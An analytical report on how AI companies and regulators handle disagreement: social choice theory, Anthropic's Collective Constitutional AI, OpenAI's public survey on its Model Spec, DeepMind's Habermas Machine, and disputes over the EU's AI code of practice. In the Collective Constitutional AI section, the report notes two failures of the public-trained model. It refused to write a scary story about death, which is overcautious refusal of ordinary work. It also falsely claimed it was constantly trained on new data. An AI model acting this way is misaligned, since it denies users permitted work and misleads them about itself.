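Even private matters can cause conflict when people care about one another's choices. Mishra relies on a theorem of Sen's, which shows that no rule can always respect unanimous preferences and also give at least two people the final say over a private matter of their own. Mishra's example, about whether a chatbot should call a political party fascist, does not produce this conflict, because respecting both people's rights leads to the answer that one of them likes best. A case closer to Sen's original involves two colleagues, Ana and Ben, and a chatbot that tells crude jokes to one of them or to neither. Ana would most like neither of them to hear the jokes,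 but would rather hear them herself than let Ben enjoy them. Ben would most like Ana to hear them, then himself, then neither. If each decides whether to hear the jokes, Ana refuses and Ben accepts, so only Ben hears them, although both would have preferred that only Ana did.

Mishra concludes that a democratically trained model will always violate someone's private preferences, but Sen's theorem shows only that this can happen. If Ana and Ben cared only about their own chatbots, they could each have what they wanted. When they do care about each other's chatbots, the company can reasonably ignore those preferences and let each of them control their own settings.

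Giving each group its own model does not resolve a disagreement when the decision has shared consequences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies such decisions, including how to allocate donated kidneys and distribute charitable food. Two patients who need the same kidney cannot each use an allocation system that puts them first. The benefits agency needs one policy on when to suspend payments, and the AI company cannot withhold its model to satisfy the security officials while also releasing it to satisfy the developers.

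Many cases are harder to classify. A user may consider a chatbot's political opinions private, while other people worry about how millions of such conversations will affect an election. Before a company can offer each group its own model, someone has to decide which behaviour users may choose for themselves, and people may disagree about that as much as they do about the behaviour itself.

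## Public input into how AI models behave

A company can let users choose how formal a chatbot sounds, but it still has to set the default and decide which settings users can't change. Its staff usually make these choices. Since 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about a thousand people for their views, and researchers at Google DeepMind have tested whether a language model can help small groups agree on a common statement. All three had to decide what to do when people disagreed.

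### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic has trained its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI, which uses a written list of principles called a constitution. The model writes two answers to a prompt, and a language model picks the better one according to a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." Further training makes answers like the chosen one more likely. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate such a list more easily than the choices of annotators in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

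Anthropic compiled its first constitution itself, drawing partly on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 2023, it used public input to create a second one with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that studies how the public can help govern technology. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes the process and compares models trained on the two versions.

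A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults and balanced the sample by age, gender, income and region, but its records did not allow balancing by race. Participants had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months, because pilot studies without this filter had attracted spam. The filter probably improved the answers, but it excluded people who are affected by AI but take little interest in it.

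The participants used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues report in *Polis* (2021) that local and national decision-making bodies have used it, and Blair, de Raaij and colleagues report in *The Structure of Bridging* (2026) that it informed Taiwan's policy on ride-sharing. The researchers supplied 21 "seed" statements as examples. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

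Moderators cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates and any that were nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because a constitution could not give the model that ability. Removing it makes sense for training, but it meant that nobody could vote on whether a chatbot ought to report its users.

### The consensus score

Polis looks for statements that appeal to people who otherwise disagree. Most participants see only some of the statements, so it first fills in the missing votes. It then places each participant on a two-dimensional map, with people who voted alike close together, and a clustering program divides the map into opinion groups. In this case it found two groups, with 708 and 386 members. The total of 1,094 is more than the reported number of participants, and Huang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

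For each statement, the group-aware consensus score is

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

with one more factor for each additional group. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a guide by the organisation behind Polis, recommends estimating each share as

(agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)

so that a few early votes do not produce an extreme result. If eight of ten voters agree, the estimate is 9/12, or 75%. If 800 of 1,000 agree, it is 79.9%. With no votes at all, it is 50%.

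Huang and colleagues kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest score to qualify was 0.723. The table applies this cut-off to three invented statements, using the real group sizes.

| Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone together | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Included |
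| 100% | 70% | 89% | 0.70 | Discarded |
| 95% | 60% | 83% | 0.57 | Discarded |

The second statement is more popular overall than the first but fails because of group B. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right. A statement needs at least 72.3% support in each group, so about 107 members of group B, a tenth of all participants, could block one that everybody else supported. But the minority can only block statements, so a principle that group B cares strongly about is still discarded if group A is indifferent to it.

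Huang and colleagues chose the cut-off only to match the length of the existing constitution, because they thought training was more likely to work that way. They acknowledge that other thresholds were possible. The median statement scored 0.70, so many statements fell just short, and chance probably decided some of these cases. Statements received about 139 votes on average, perhaps 49 of them from group B. If 85% of each group agreed, sampling error alone could easily move the score by 0.1 in either direction.

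The score also depends on the clustering. A statement with 85% support in every group scores 0.72 if the program finds two groups and 0.61 if it finds three. Blair and colleagues object to relying on any single division of participants, because it may miss other important splits. People who divide one way over free speech may divide differently over privacy.

They also show that the score can favour lopsided support. Suppose one group contains 70 people and the other 30, and two statements each have 60 supporters. The first has 60% support in both groups and scores 0.36. The second has the support of everyone in the small group and 43% of the large one, and scores 0.43. The second scores higher because its supporters include 30 people from each group. Remesh, a rival platform that the United Nations has used in Libya, scores each statement by its lowest approval rate in any group, and so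 ranks the first higher.

Blair and colleagues propose dropping the fixed groups. Under one of their measures, a statement scores higher the more often pairs of its supporters disagree about other statements. In tests on real data, their measures were much less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's method. This would have helped in Anthropic's case, where the average participant voted on only about one statement in seven.

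### The discarded statements

Some statements failed because few people in either group liked them. These included "AI should be an ordained minister", "AI should have emotion" and a demand that developers not train AI on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion.

Other statements divided the groups. Huang and colleagues give two opposing examples, one putting the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other putting personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. The consensus filter discarded both. The researchers, not members of the public, had written them as seed statements to cover a range of views.

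The other seeds show a similar pattern. The researchers had labelled eight of the 21 potentially controversial. The final constitution has no close counterpart to seven of these, including statements about free speech, historical injustice, marginalised communities, non-Western perspectives and support for democracy. At least nine of the 13 uncontroversial seeds survived in recognisable form, including those about being helpful and not endorsing torture.

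Users can still ask about questions that the constitution leaves out, such as whether a city should restrict car use to reduce pollution. The model still has to answer, so it will rely on its earlier training and on broader principles, such as presenting all sides of a situation. Most participants may have wanted balanced answers to such questions, but the filter would also have left these questions out if participants had strongly wanted the model to take a position and had disagreed about which one.

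Huang and colleagues offer a more optimistic reading, that the public may agree about AI across partisan lines. They measured how divisive each statement was with

polarisation = 1 − |agree − disagree| / all votes

which is 1 for an even split and 0 when everyone votes the same way. The median was 0.25. If nobody passes, that corresponds to a vote of 87.5% to 12.5%. This figure covers all 275 statements, so the filter did not produce it. Part of the explanation is that many statements were very general. Hardly anyone would oppose an AI that is "fair and impartial", although stakeholders in the earlier lending example would have applied those words differently. Huang and colleagues accept that people may share a principle and disagree about how to implement it.

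### From principles to behaviour

The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." This produced a public constitution of 75 principles, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's 58. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. It also described behaviour to encourage more often than Anthropic's version, which concentrated on behaviour to avoid.

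Merging affected how much weight each idea received, because training applies an idea more often when several principles in a constitution repeat it. Anthropic's constitution contained many repetitions, including six uses of the word "harmless", while the researchers removed most repetition from the public one. They also treated every remaining principle equally, regardless of how much people cared about it.

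They then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The public and standard models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%), and human raters found them about equally helpful. The standard model led by 22 Elo points on harmlessness, which means it would win about 53% of comparisons. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, especially disability.

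On a test of political opinions, the public model's answers matched those of Americans two to three percentage points less closely than the standard model's did, across the whole political spectrum. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the public model refusing more often to give an opinion. The lower match is not necessarily a failure, because people who want a chatbot to keep out of politics do not want it to copy their own views.

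When a researcher asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it was not, while the standard model declined to take a view. The public model also refused to write a scary story about death, in line with a principle to choose the "least scary" response. People who agreed that AI should not be scary may have been thinking of threats to humanity rather than scary fiction.

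The public model also replied "Absolutely!" when asked whether it could learn new things, and claimed that it was designed to keep learning and that its creators were constantly training it on new data. The standard model correctly said that it could not. The public constitution contains one principle about showing improvement and several about honesty, and here the model seems to have followed the one about improvement. Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve such conflicts, and say that real use would need much more human input on how to do so.

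These examples suggest that the constitution changed the model, but they are weak evidence that the public's wishes did. In one of the main illustrations, the public model's output supports a principle about giving information only with high confidence, which began as one of the researchers' own seed statements. The researchers also had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows any specific principle. A better test would be to show participants pairs of answers, one from each model, and ask which ones match what they voted for.

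### Anthropic's later constitution

The website told participants that their votes would produce rules to "directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior". The researchers trained an experimental model on those rules, but Anthropic did not replace Claude's constitution with them. According to the model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, the company added one principle from the project, which encourages respect for disability rights. The exercise therefore affected a commercial product, but Anthropic chose which part of the result to use.

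In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. It replaces a list of short principles with mostly explanations and priorities for the model to apply with judgement. Anthropic said it had asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for feedback. Like METR's evaluators, these experts have no mandate from the public, and Anthropic kept the final decision. A long document that relies on judgement is also harder to put to a vote than 275 separate sentences. Participants could vote on particular cases instead, which is closer to what OpenAI did.

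### OpenAI's collective alignment survey

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. When it updated the document in February 2025, the company mentioned pilot studies with about 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language.

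Each participant saw 5 to 20 invented requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. Participants did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

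The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Model Spec. OpenAI concedes that the Spec leaves room for interpretation and that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced the ranker. Some of the agreement may come from what the ranker had already learned about those preferences. OpenAI also selected the requests, and a different set could have produced a different figure.

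OpenAI tried two methods of turning the gaps into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns of disagreement, drafted new wording and checked whether the wording brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model then judged whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that people would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method had missed this. But a researcher could not read every response from a much larger group of participants.

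OpenAI's internal reviewers decided what to do with the proposals. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consulting firm's summary, lists three of the outcomes.

| Subject | Participants' view | OpenAI's decision in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience | The existing wording needed clarifying | Adopted: such content is allowed whatever the topic, party or politician, unless it manipulates people by exploiting their characteristics |
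| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Many wanted more of it | Refused, because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting |
| Erotica for consenting adults | A large share supported it | Deferred, pending research and safeguards |

The adopted change clarified a rule, whereas the other two would have allowed the models to do more. OpenAI had warned that it was less likely to accept changes to its highest-level rules. It also had a reasonable argument for refusing tailored political content. Participants judged single answers to single users, so nothing prompted them to consider what would happen if campaigns sent millions of personalised messages. Their preferences about one conversation are therefore poor evidence about a policy that affects everyone else. OpenAI could have explained the risk to the participants and asked again, but it did not check its final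 proposals with them.

OpenAI soon reversed its decision on erotica, saying in October 2025 that it would allow erotic content for adults. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, answered critics by writing that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*. Many participants had wanted this change, but the survey did not necessarily cause it, since OpenAI had already intended to move in that direction.

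According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), anyone at the company can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change, and a broad group of "cross-functional stakeholders" from departments such as research, product, safety and legal approves the final text. The public can send feedback, which OpenAI says has led to many changes. In the framework of Mushkani and colleagues, this is participation led by a private organisation, where the public's influence depends on how much of its input the company chooses to use.

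### Keeping or removing conflicting views

In January 2026, OpenAI published the criteria that participants in its earlier survey had used to judge the answers (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026, *CoVal*). For each request, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to +10 and could add their own. After cleaning, the dataset contained 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria.

The full version keeps criteria that contradict each other, while the core version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each request. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version includes one criterion for leaving out moral or religious commentary and another for including relevant Islamic context. The core version drops both and keeps criteria for a neutral tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies. Hitzig and colleagues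 acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

Even the full version does not treat all criteria equally. When Hitzig and colleagues use it to score an answer, each criterion counts in proportion to

average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

A criterion with 16 raters therefore counts twice as much as one with a single rater and the same average. Each criterion that a participant wrote had only one rater, because nobody else saw it. This gives the ready-made criteria an advantage, though a smaller one than if the researchers had multiplied by the number of raters.

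In a follow-up study, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the requests. Both versions predicted an individual's choice between two answers a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They predicted the crowd's average ranking better, with the full version getting 75% of pairs right and the core version 76%. Removing the conflicting criteria therefore did not reduce accuracy on this measure. But an average ranking does not show what a minority loses, and the full version is more useful to someone who wants to know why an answer would offend some users.

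### The Habermas Machine

Anthropic's and OpenAI's participants never had to respond to one another's arguments. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to add a form of deliberation, using a system they named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate.

A group of about five people each writes an opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's shared view. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose one. Members read the winning statement and write criticisms, which the system uses to draft revised statements and choose among them in the same way. Finally, the members themselves vote between the statements selected using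 the predicted rankings.

The experiments involved 5,734 participants. In one, a member of the public acted as mediator and wrote a rival statement from the same opinions. Participants preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time and judged them clearer, more informative and less biased. This is a modest lead over amateurs, and it does not show that the machine would do better than a professional mediator who could ask questions and talk to people in private.

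Agreement within groups also rose by about eight percentage points on average, roughly what would happen if four people in a hundred changed sides on an evenly split question. A virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative UK sample produced similar results.

The researchers also compared the statements with the members' opinions and criticisms to see whether the machine simply adopted the majority's view. Successful statements included dissenting points while respecting the majority's position. The round of criticism gives dissenters a second chance to influence the text, which Polis does not offer once a statement has failed. But a group of five, like a small panel chosen by lottery, can easily miss a small minority. Several groups could each write a considerate statement without hearing from the people the policy would harm most.

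It is also unclear how much of the agreement would last once a decision had to be made. A statement that "the voting age should change only with proper civic education" could satisfy both sides because each expects a different policy to follow. Organisers could test this by asking participants afterwards what they think the statement requires. If their answers differ as much as their original opinions did, the wording has become more acceptable but the disagreement has not shrunk. The changes in participants' own positions are better evidence that disagreement narrowed, though they do not show whether people had learned something or just wanted to go along with the group.

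### Finding, creating and avoiding agreement

The three methods treat contested questions differently.

| | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's survey | Habermas Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people judge | General statements about AI | Answers to specific requests | Statements about public policy |
| How the organisers look for agreement | They multiply agreement rates across opinion groups | They compare people's rankings with the Model Spec | A model drafts statements and predicts who will like them |
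| What happens to contested points | They fall below the cut-off | Company reviewers adopt, refuse or defer changes | Members criticise the draft, and the model revises it |
| Who decides how to use the result | The researchers and Anthropic | OpenAI | No binding decision follows |

Polis mostly finds existing agreement and sets disagreement aside, but it may also create agreement. The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* reports that observers have asked whether Polis is meant to survey opinion or to develop consensus, since participants may see results while still taking part. Seeing that most people support a statement could persuade a participant to vote for it.

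OpenAI's survey can reveal disagreement between the public and the company, which a consensus filter is not designed to detect. The survey is less suited to handling disagreement among members of the public. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research, while acknowledging that no single default would satisfy everyone.

Only the Habermas Machine is designed to revise the proposal in response to objections. This suits questions on which people might accept a compromise. It is less suitable where a minority needs protection regardless of what the group agrees on, because a well-written statement may make it harder for the last dissenter to keep objecting.

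A developer could combine the methods by using Polis to find the principles that nobody disputes, showing people specific answers to learn where those principles fail, and reserving deliberation for the contested cases. It should also publish the contested cases, give the arguments on each side, and say who settled them. Otherwise, if a constitution doesn't mention free speech, readers may assume the public had no views on it.

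### The flattening critique

All three methods assume that people can express what matters to them as a short statement, a ranking or a written opinion. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) argues that these formats can hide deeper disagreements. People may disagree about what a thing is, as well as what they want from it. One person may see a street as a transport route, another as a place of refuge, and a third as somewhere the police watch them. If a system records only whether each of them rates the street as "safe", its designers have already chosen one way of describing the street.

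Mushkani calls this ontological flattening and gives four conditions for it. The idea must be contested or depend on its setting. The system must reduce it to a fixed category, score or rule. This reduction must remove disagreement or context. The people affected must have no real power to challenge or revise the category. The fourth condition separates flattening from ordinary simplification, which every computer system needs.

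Mushkani's main example is a project on AI-generated images of public spaces. Thirty community organisations took part over two years, and participants proposed 634 concepts. Workshops reduced these to six criteria, including comfort, safety and inclusivity. The project then collected 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images and used majority votes to train an image model. People preferred its images to the original model's more often than not, but they gave many comparisons a neutral verdict. A neutral verdict might mean that the images were equally good, that they were good in different ways, or that nobody can judge from a picture whether a square is inclusive, and training on a single preferred image doesn't distinguish between these cases.

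Anthropic's public constitution meets some of these conditions. The researchers turned the contested ideas of "harm" and "fairness" into fixed instructions. The constitution does not show where participants disagreed, but Huang and colleagues published the votes and explained their choices, so an outsider can recover much of what was left out. However, participants could not revise the list of instructions or object when researchers merged their statement with someone else's.

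A defender could reply that more open categories would not solve the problem, because participants who may redefine "safety" will probably disagree about the new definition too, and somebody will have to choose one before training starts. Longer discussion also costs more and attracts people with more free time. Mushkani does not claim that pluralistic methods fail, and accepts simplification when its scope is limited, its reasons are documented, dissent stays on record and affected people can seek a revision or appeal.

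The last of these, a right to revise or appeal, is the most demanding because it would let outsiders reopen a decision that the company considered finished. Anthropic and OpenAI could meet the others by publishing more. A modest version of this right would let participants see how the company had interpreted their statements, test the resulting model, and require the company to answer their objections publicly. The company would still make the final choice, but participants could point out misinterpretations, for example if their dislike of frightening AI had become a ban on ghost stories.

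## Bargaining power in the writing of AI rules

In bargaining, each party can withhold something the other wants. Participants in Anthropic's and OpenAI's projects could tell the companies what they wanted, but they could not withhold anything the companies needed. When officials write rules that companies may accept or decline, a company can threaten not to sign, and the threat may change the rules.

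### Leverage and capture

A party's leverage depends on how well it would do without an agreement. Suppose a company would spend €10 million to prove to a regulator, by its own methods, that it complies with a law. If the regulator also accepts a voluntary code as a way of showing compliance, and the code costs €9 million to follow, the company will sign it. If a campaign group persuades the drafters to add a test costing €2 million, signing will cost €11 million and the company will refuse. The drafters can then drop the test or lose the signature. Alternatively, the regulator can promise to examine non-signatories more closely. If that raises the cost of not signing to €12 million, the company will sign the stricter code.

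The campaign group may have an excellent argument for the test, but because it isn't a signatory, it can only refuse to take part. That matters if the organisers need its participation to make the result look legitimate. Companies gain leverage by acting together, because a regulator can single out one company that refuses to sign, but if they all refuse, the code has failed.

A rule-making process is captured when it comes to serve those it should constrain. Companies' approval of a rule does not prove capture, since drafters may have dropped a proposed test after engineers explained why it could not work. The evidence would be stronger if companies had access others lacked, the text then moved towards their requests, and drafters gave reasons that did not address the objections. It would be stronger still if drafters accepted a weak argument from a company that might refuse to sign and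 rejected a better one from a group that was not being asked to sign. Burdensome new duties for companies in the final text would count against capture.

### How the European code came about

The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task. All providers must have a copyright policy, and most must document their models. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a briefing from the think tank CSIS, explains that Article 56 provides for a code of practice that turns these duties into working rules.

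The European Commission's AI Office invited applications in July 2024. According to the Commission's March 2025 progress report, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September. They included model providers, companies that build on the models, copyright holders, academics and civil society groups.

Thirteen experts wrote the text as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. The groups covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance within companies. The AI Office chose the experts partly because they had no financial interest in the outcome. They included Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

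Participants could comment during working group meetings or in writing. Model providers also had separate workshops with the chairs in each drafting round. The Commission justified these workshops by calling the providers the code's main addressees.

The chairs released the first draft on 14 November 2024. Oliver, Peukert and colleagues reported 354 submissions on it in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, released on 19 December. They received another 336 on the second draft before releasing the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on 11 March 2025. They missed the Act's 2 May deadline, and the Commission published the final text on 10 July.

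The code became less prescriptive over successive drafts. The second draft had 19 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk and sample performance indicators, such as the percentage of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level. The chairs removed the indicators from the third draft and reduced these commitments to 16. The final text has ten. The lower number is poor evidence that the code was weakened, because drafters can merge two commitments without removing a duty, but removing the indicators makes compliance harder to check.

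*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the final rules on safety and security. Before releasing a model, a provider must identify its systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the provider must add safeguards and assess the risks again. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than an existing safe model or the provider cannot find suitable evaluators. The provider gives the AI Office an unredacted copy of its risk management framework.

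Providers still set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and must justify them. They must also describe "whether and, if so, by what process" outsiders, including governments, influence decisions to develop or release a model. A provider could apparently satisfy this requirement by stating that outsiders have no influence.

### Who signed and how the code works now

Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM, were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 full signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI. Meta refused to sign. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

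The Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, have accepted the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty, though following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance. Signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the AI Office can start enforcing the underlying duties in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones.

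A company that refuses to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models must still obey the law. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a law firm's briefing, warns that non-signatories may face closer scrutiny. This is the main limit on companies' leverage, because closer scrutiny allows a code to be stricter before companies prefer not to sign it.

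### The dispute over discrimination

In every draft, the chairs had to decide whether large-scale illegal discrimination was a systemic risk that every provider of an advanced model must assess. The dispute was over whether the company that trains a model must look for such discrimination before release or can leave the search to businesses that use the model in their own products.

In the first draft, the chairs named six systemic risks: large-scale illegal discrimination, cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, and large-scale persuasion and manipulation.

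In the second draft, the chairs kept discrimination as one of five mandatory risks but defined it more narrowly. The definition covered harm from a model's own tendencies, for example when many organisations use a biased model for important decisions, but not deliberate misuse or lawful expression. The chairs also created a category of risks that providers only had to consider, including invasions of privacy.

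In the third draft, the drafters moved discrimination into the weaker category. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the digital rights group CDT quotes their explanation that such risks are "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws".

Samwald and colleagues name four mandatory risks in the final text: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Non-discrimination appears only in a long list of examples that providers "will draw upon" when they look for other systemic risks.

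| Version | Place of large-scale illegal discrimination | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | One of six named systemic risks | Treat it as systemic |
| Second draft, December 2024 | One of five mandatory risks, more narrowly defined | Include it in the risk assessment |
| Third draft, March 2025 | On the optional list | Consider it if reasonably foreseeable, and assess it fully only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities |
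| Final text, July 2025 | An example, outside the four mandatory risks | Consider it when listing possible risks, and assess it fully only if the provider identifies it as systemic |

The final wording is slightly firmer than the third draft's, because providers must draw on the examples whether or not they regard the harm as foreseeable. They must also take account of relevant information from the AI Office, so the Office could press them to look at discrimination. But the provider first decides whether discrimination is a systemic risk of its model. If it concludes that it is not, the code does not require it to develop scenarios, test the model for bias or decide how much bias is acceptable.

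### The legal argument

One argument for removing discrimination from the mandatory list comes from the Act's definition of systemic risk. Such a risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If a new model ranks CVs with foreign names below otherwise identical ones, and a much weaker model did the same years ago, then on a strict reading the bias is not specific to advanced capabilities, even if thousands of employers use the new model. The chairs read the definition this way in a statement on the final chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

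CDT replies that one of the Act's recitals lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks of these models. The recital is not binding, but it is good evidence of what lawmakers had in mind. CDT also cites research in which larger language models understood African-American English better than smaller ones but were more prejudiced against its speakers. Such bias grows with the model's capabilities, so even the strict reading might include it.

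The second draft weakens the claim that the law compelled the change. The chairs had already listed "specific to high-impact capabilities" among their criteria for systemic risks, and they still made it mandatory to assess the risk of discrimination. They must have later changed their minds about how to apply the criterion or how much weight to give it. They may have had good reasons, since they had read hundreds of new submissions and warned that the second draft was unfinished.

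CDT also objects that the laws the chairs relied on leave gaps. Most of the AI Act's protections for rights apply to finished systems, not to the underlying models, and many systems fall outside the high-risk category. Article 27 requires assessments from only some of the organisations that use high-risk systems. The EU's rules for large online platforms apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so training a model does not by itself bring a company under them.

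Even a careful business may be unable to correct a bias in a model it bought, because it cannot retrain the model and, under the third draft, its supplier had to share little about the training data. Often only the developer can repair the model. A defender of the final code could answer that an employer is better placed to test for bias in hiring, because the developer does not know how the employer will use the model. This is a good reason to make employers run tests as well, but not to exempt the developer.

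### The charges of privileged access

In *Coded for Privileged Access* (April 2025), Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accuse large technology companies of weakening the code. Both groups campaign against corporate influence on politics. They relied on leaked lobbying papers and interviews, some anonymous.

The groups found that Google and Microsoft had used identical wording to ask EU member states to support moving large-scale illegal discrimination to the optional list. The chairs made that change in the next draft. The groups also point to copyright, where the companies objected to a duty to carry out "copyright due diligence" on data they obtained from others. The third draft replaced this with a duty to make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information.

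Much of the investigation concerns access. Model providers met the chairs in dedicated workshops, while about 350 other organisations attended crowded online meetings. Those participants had to submit questions in advance and vote for the ones they wanted the chairs to answer. They could not unmute themselves or write comments, so they reacted with emojis. According to the groups' sources, the AI Office promised to circulate minutes of the provider workshops but did not. Civil society organisations got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant said officials told them to expect only minor changes.

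In *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025), the European Writers' Council also calls the procedure flawed and favourable to the AI industry. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, object that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process.

The campaign groups also questioned the independence of three consultancies that helped the AI Office. Wavestone had won a partner award from Microsoft, Intellera belonged to a company that worked with several model providers, and the Centre for European Policy Studies had large technology companies among its paying members. The groups' sources said the consultancies reviewed or summarised participants' written comments. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said such ties are not automatically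 a conflict of interest but could still be a problem for democratic representation.

*Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the groups complained in June 2025 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the groups said the Commission had failed to respond to their concerns. A ruling in their favour would establish only that the Commission had hired the consultancies improperly. Showing an effect on the code would require comparing the original comments with the summaries that reached the chairs.

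### The companies' case

Google told the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. It was right about headcount. Corporate Europe Observatory says that 15 American companies made up nearly half of those invited to the provider workshops, which implies a little over 30 providers among nearly 400 organisations, so the others outnumbered them by more than ten to one. The campaign groups were also right that providers had better access to the people writing the text. Participants did not vote on the code, so headcount mattered less than it would have in a vote.

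Separate workshops had a practical reason, since providers know how they test their models and what a proposed rule would cost them, and some of this information is confidential. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain described the arrangement as a possible compromise, in which the Commission gave providers direct access and included civil society groups, although the Act did not require it to include them. But confidentiality cannot justify withholding all the minutes. The AI Office could have removed trade secrets and published the arguments so that other participants could reply.

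Providers wanted different things. Commenting on the first draft in *EU AI Act*, Hugging Face warned that heavy spending on some of the listed risks could leave too little for risks with better recent evidence. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, was also on the list for the provider workshops.

A voluntary code also needs signatories. One civil society representative told the campaign groups that it would be "a joke" if the companies refused to sign, so the drafters would have to concede enough to keep them. The companies' threats were credible. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and it did not sign. The companies also had an ally in the US government, whose mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, as Euronews (2025) reported.

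Meta refused to sign, but the code went ahead, so the drafters did not need every large company to sign. Several might have refused if the drafters had kept discrimination on the mandatory list, but there is no public record of Google or Microsoft making their signatures depend on that point.

### Was the code captured?

The evidence of unequal access is strong, because the Commission itself describes the separate workshops. The evidence that companies influenced the treatment of discrimination is weaker but still substantial. Two of them asked for a specific change, and the chairs made it in the next draft without closing the legal gaps that CDT identified. The chairs may have yielded to pressure or been persuaded. Minutes of the workshops could help show which, if they record whether the chairs discussed the definition of systemic risk or the danger of losing signatures.

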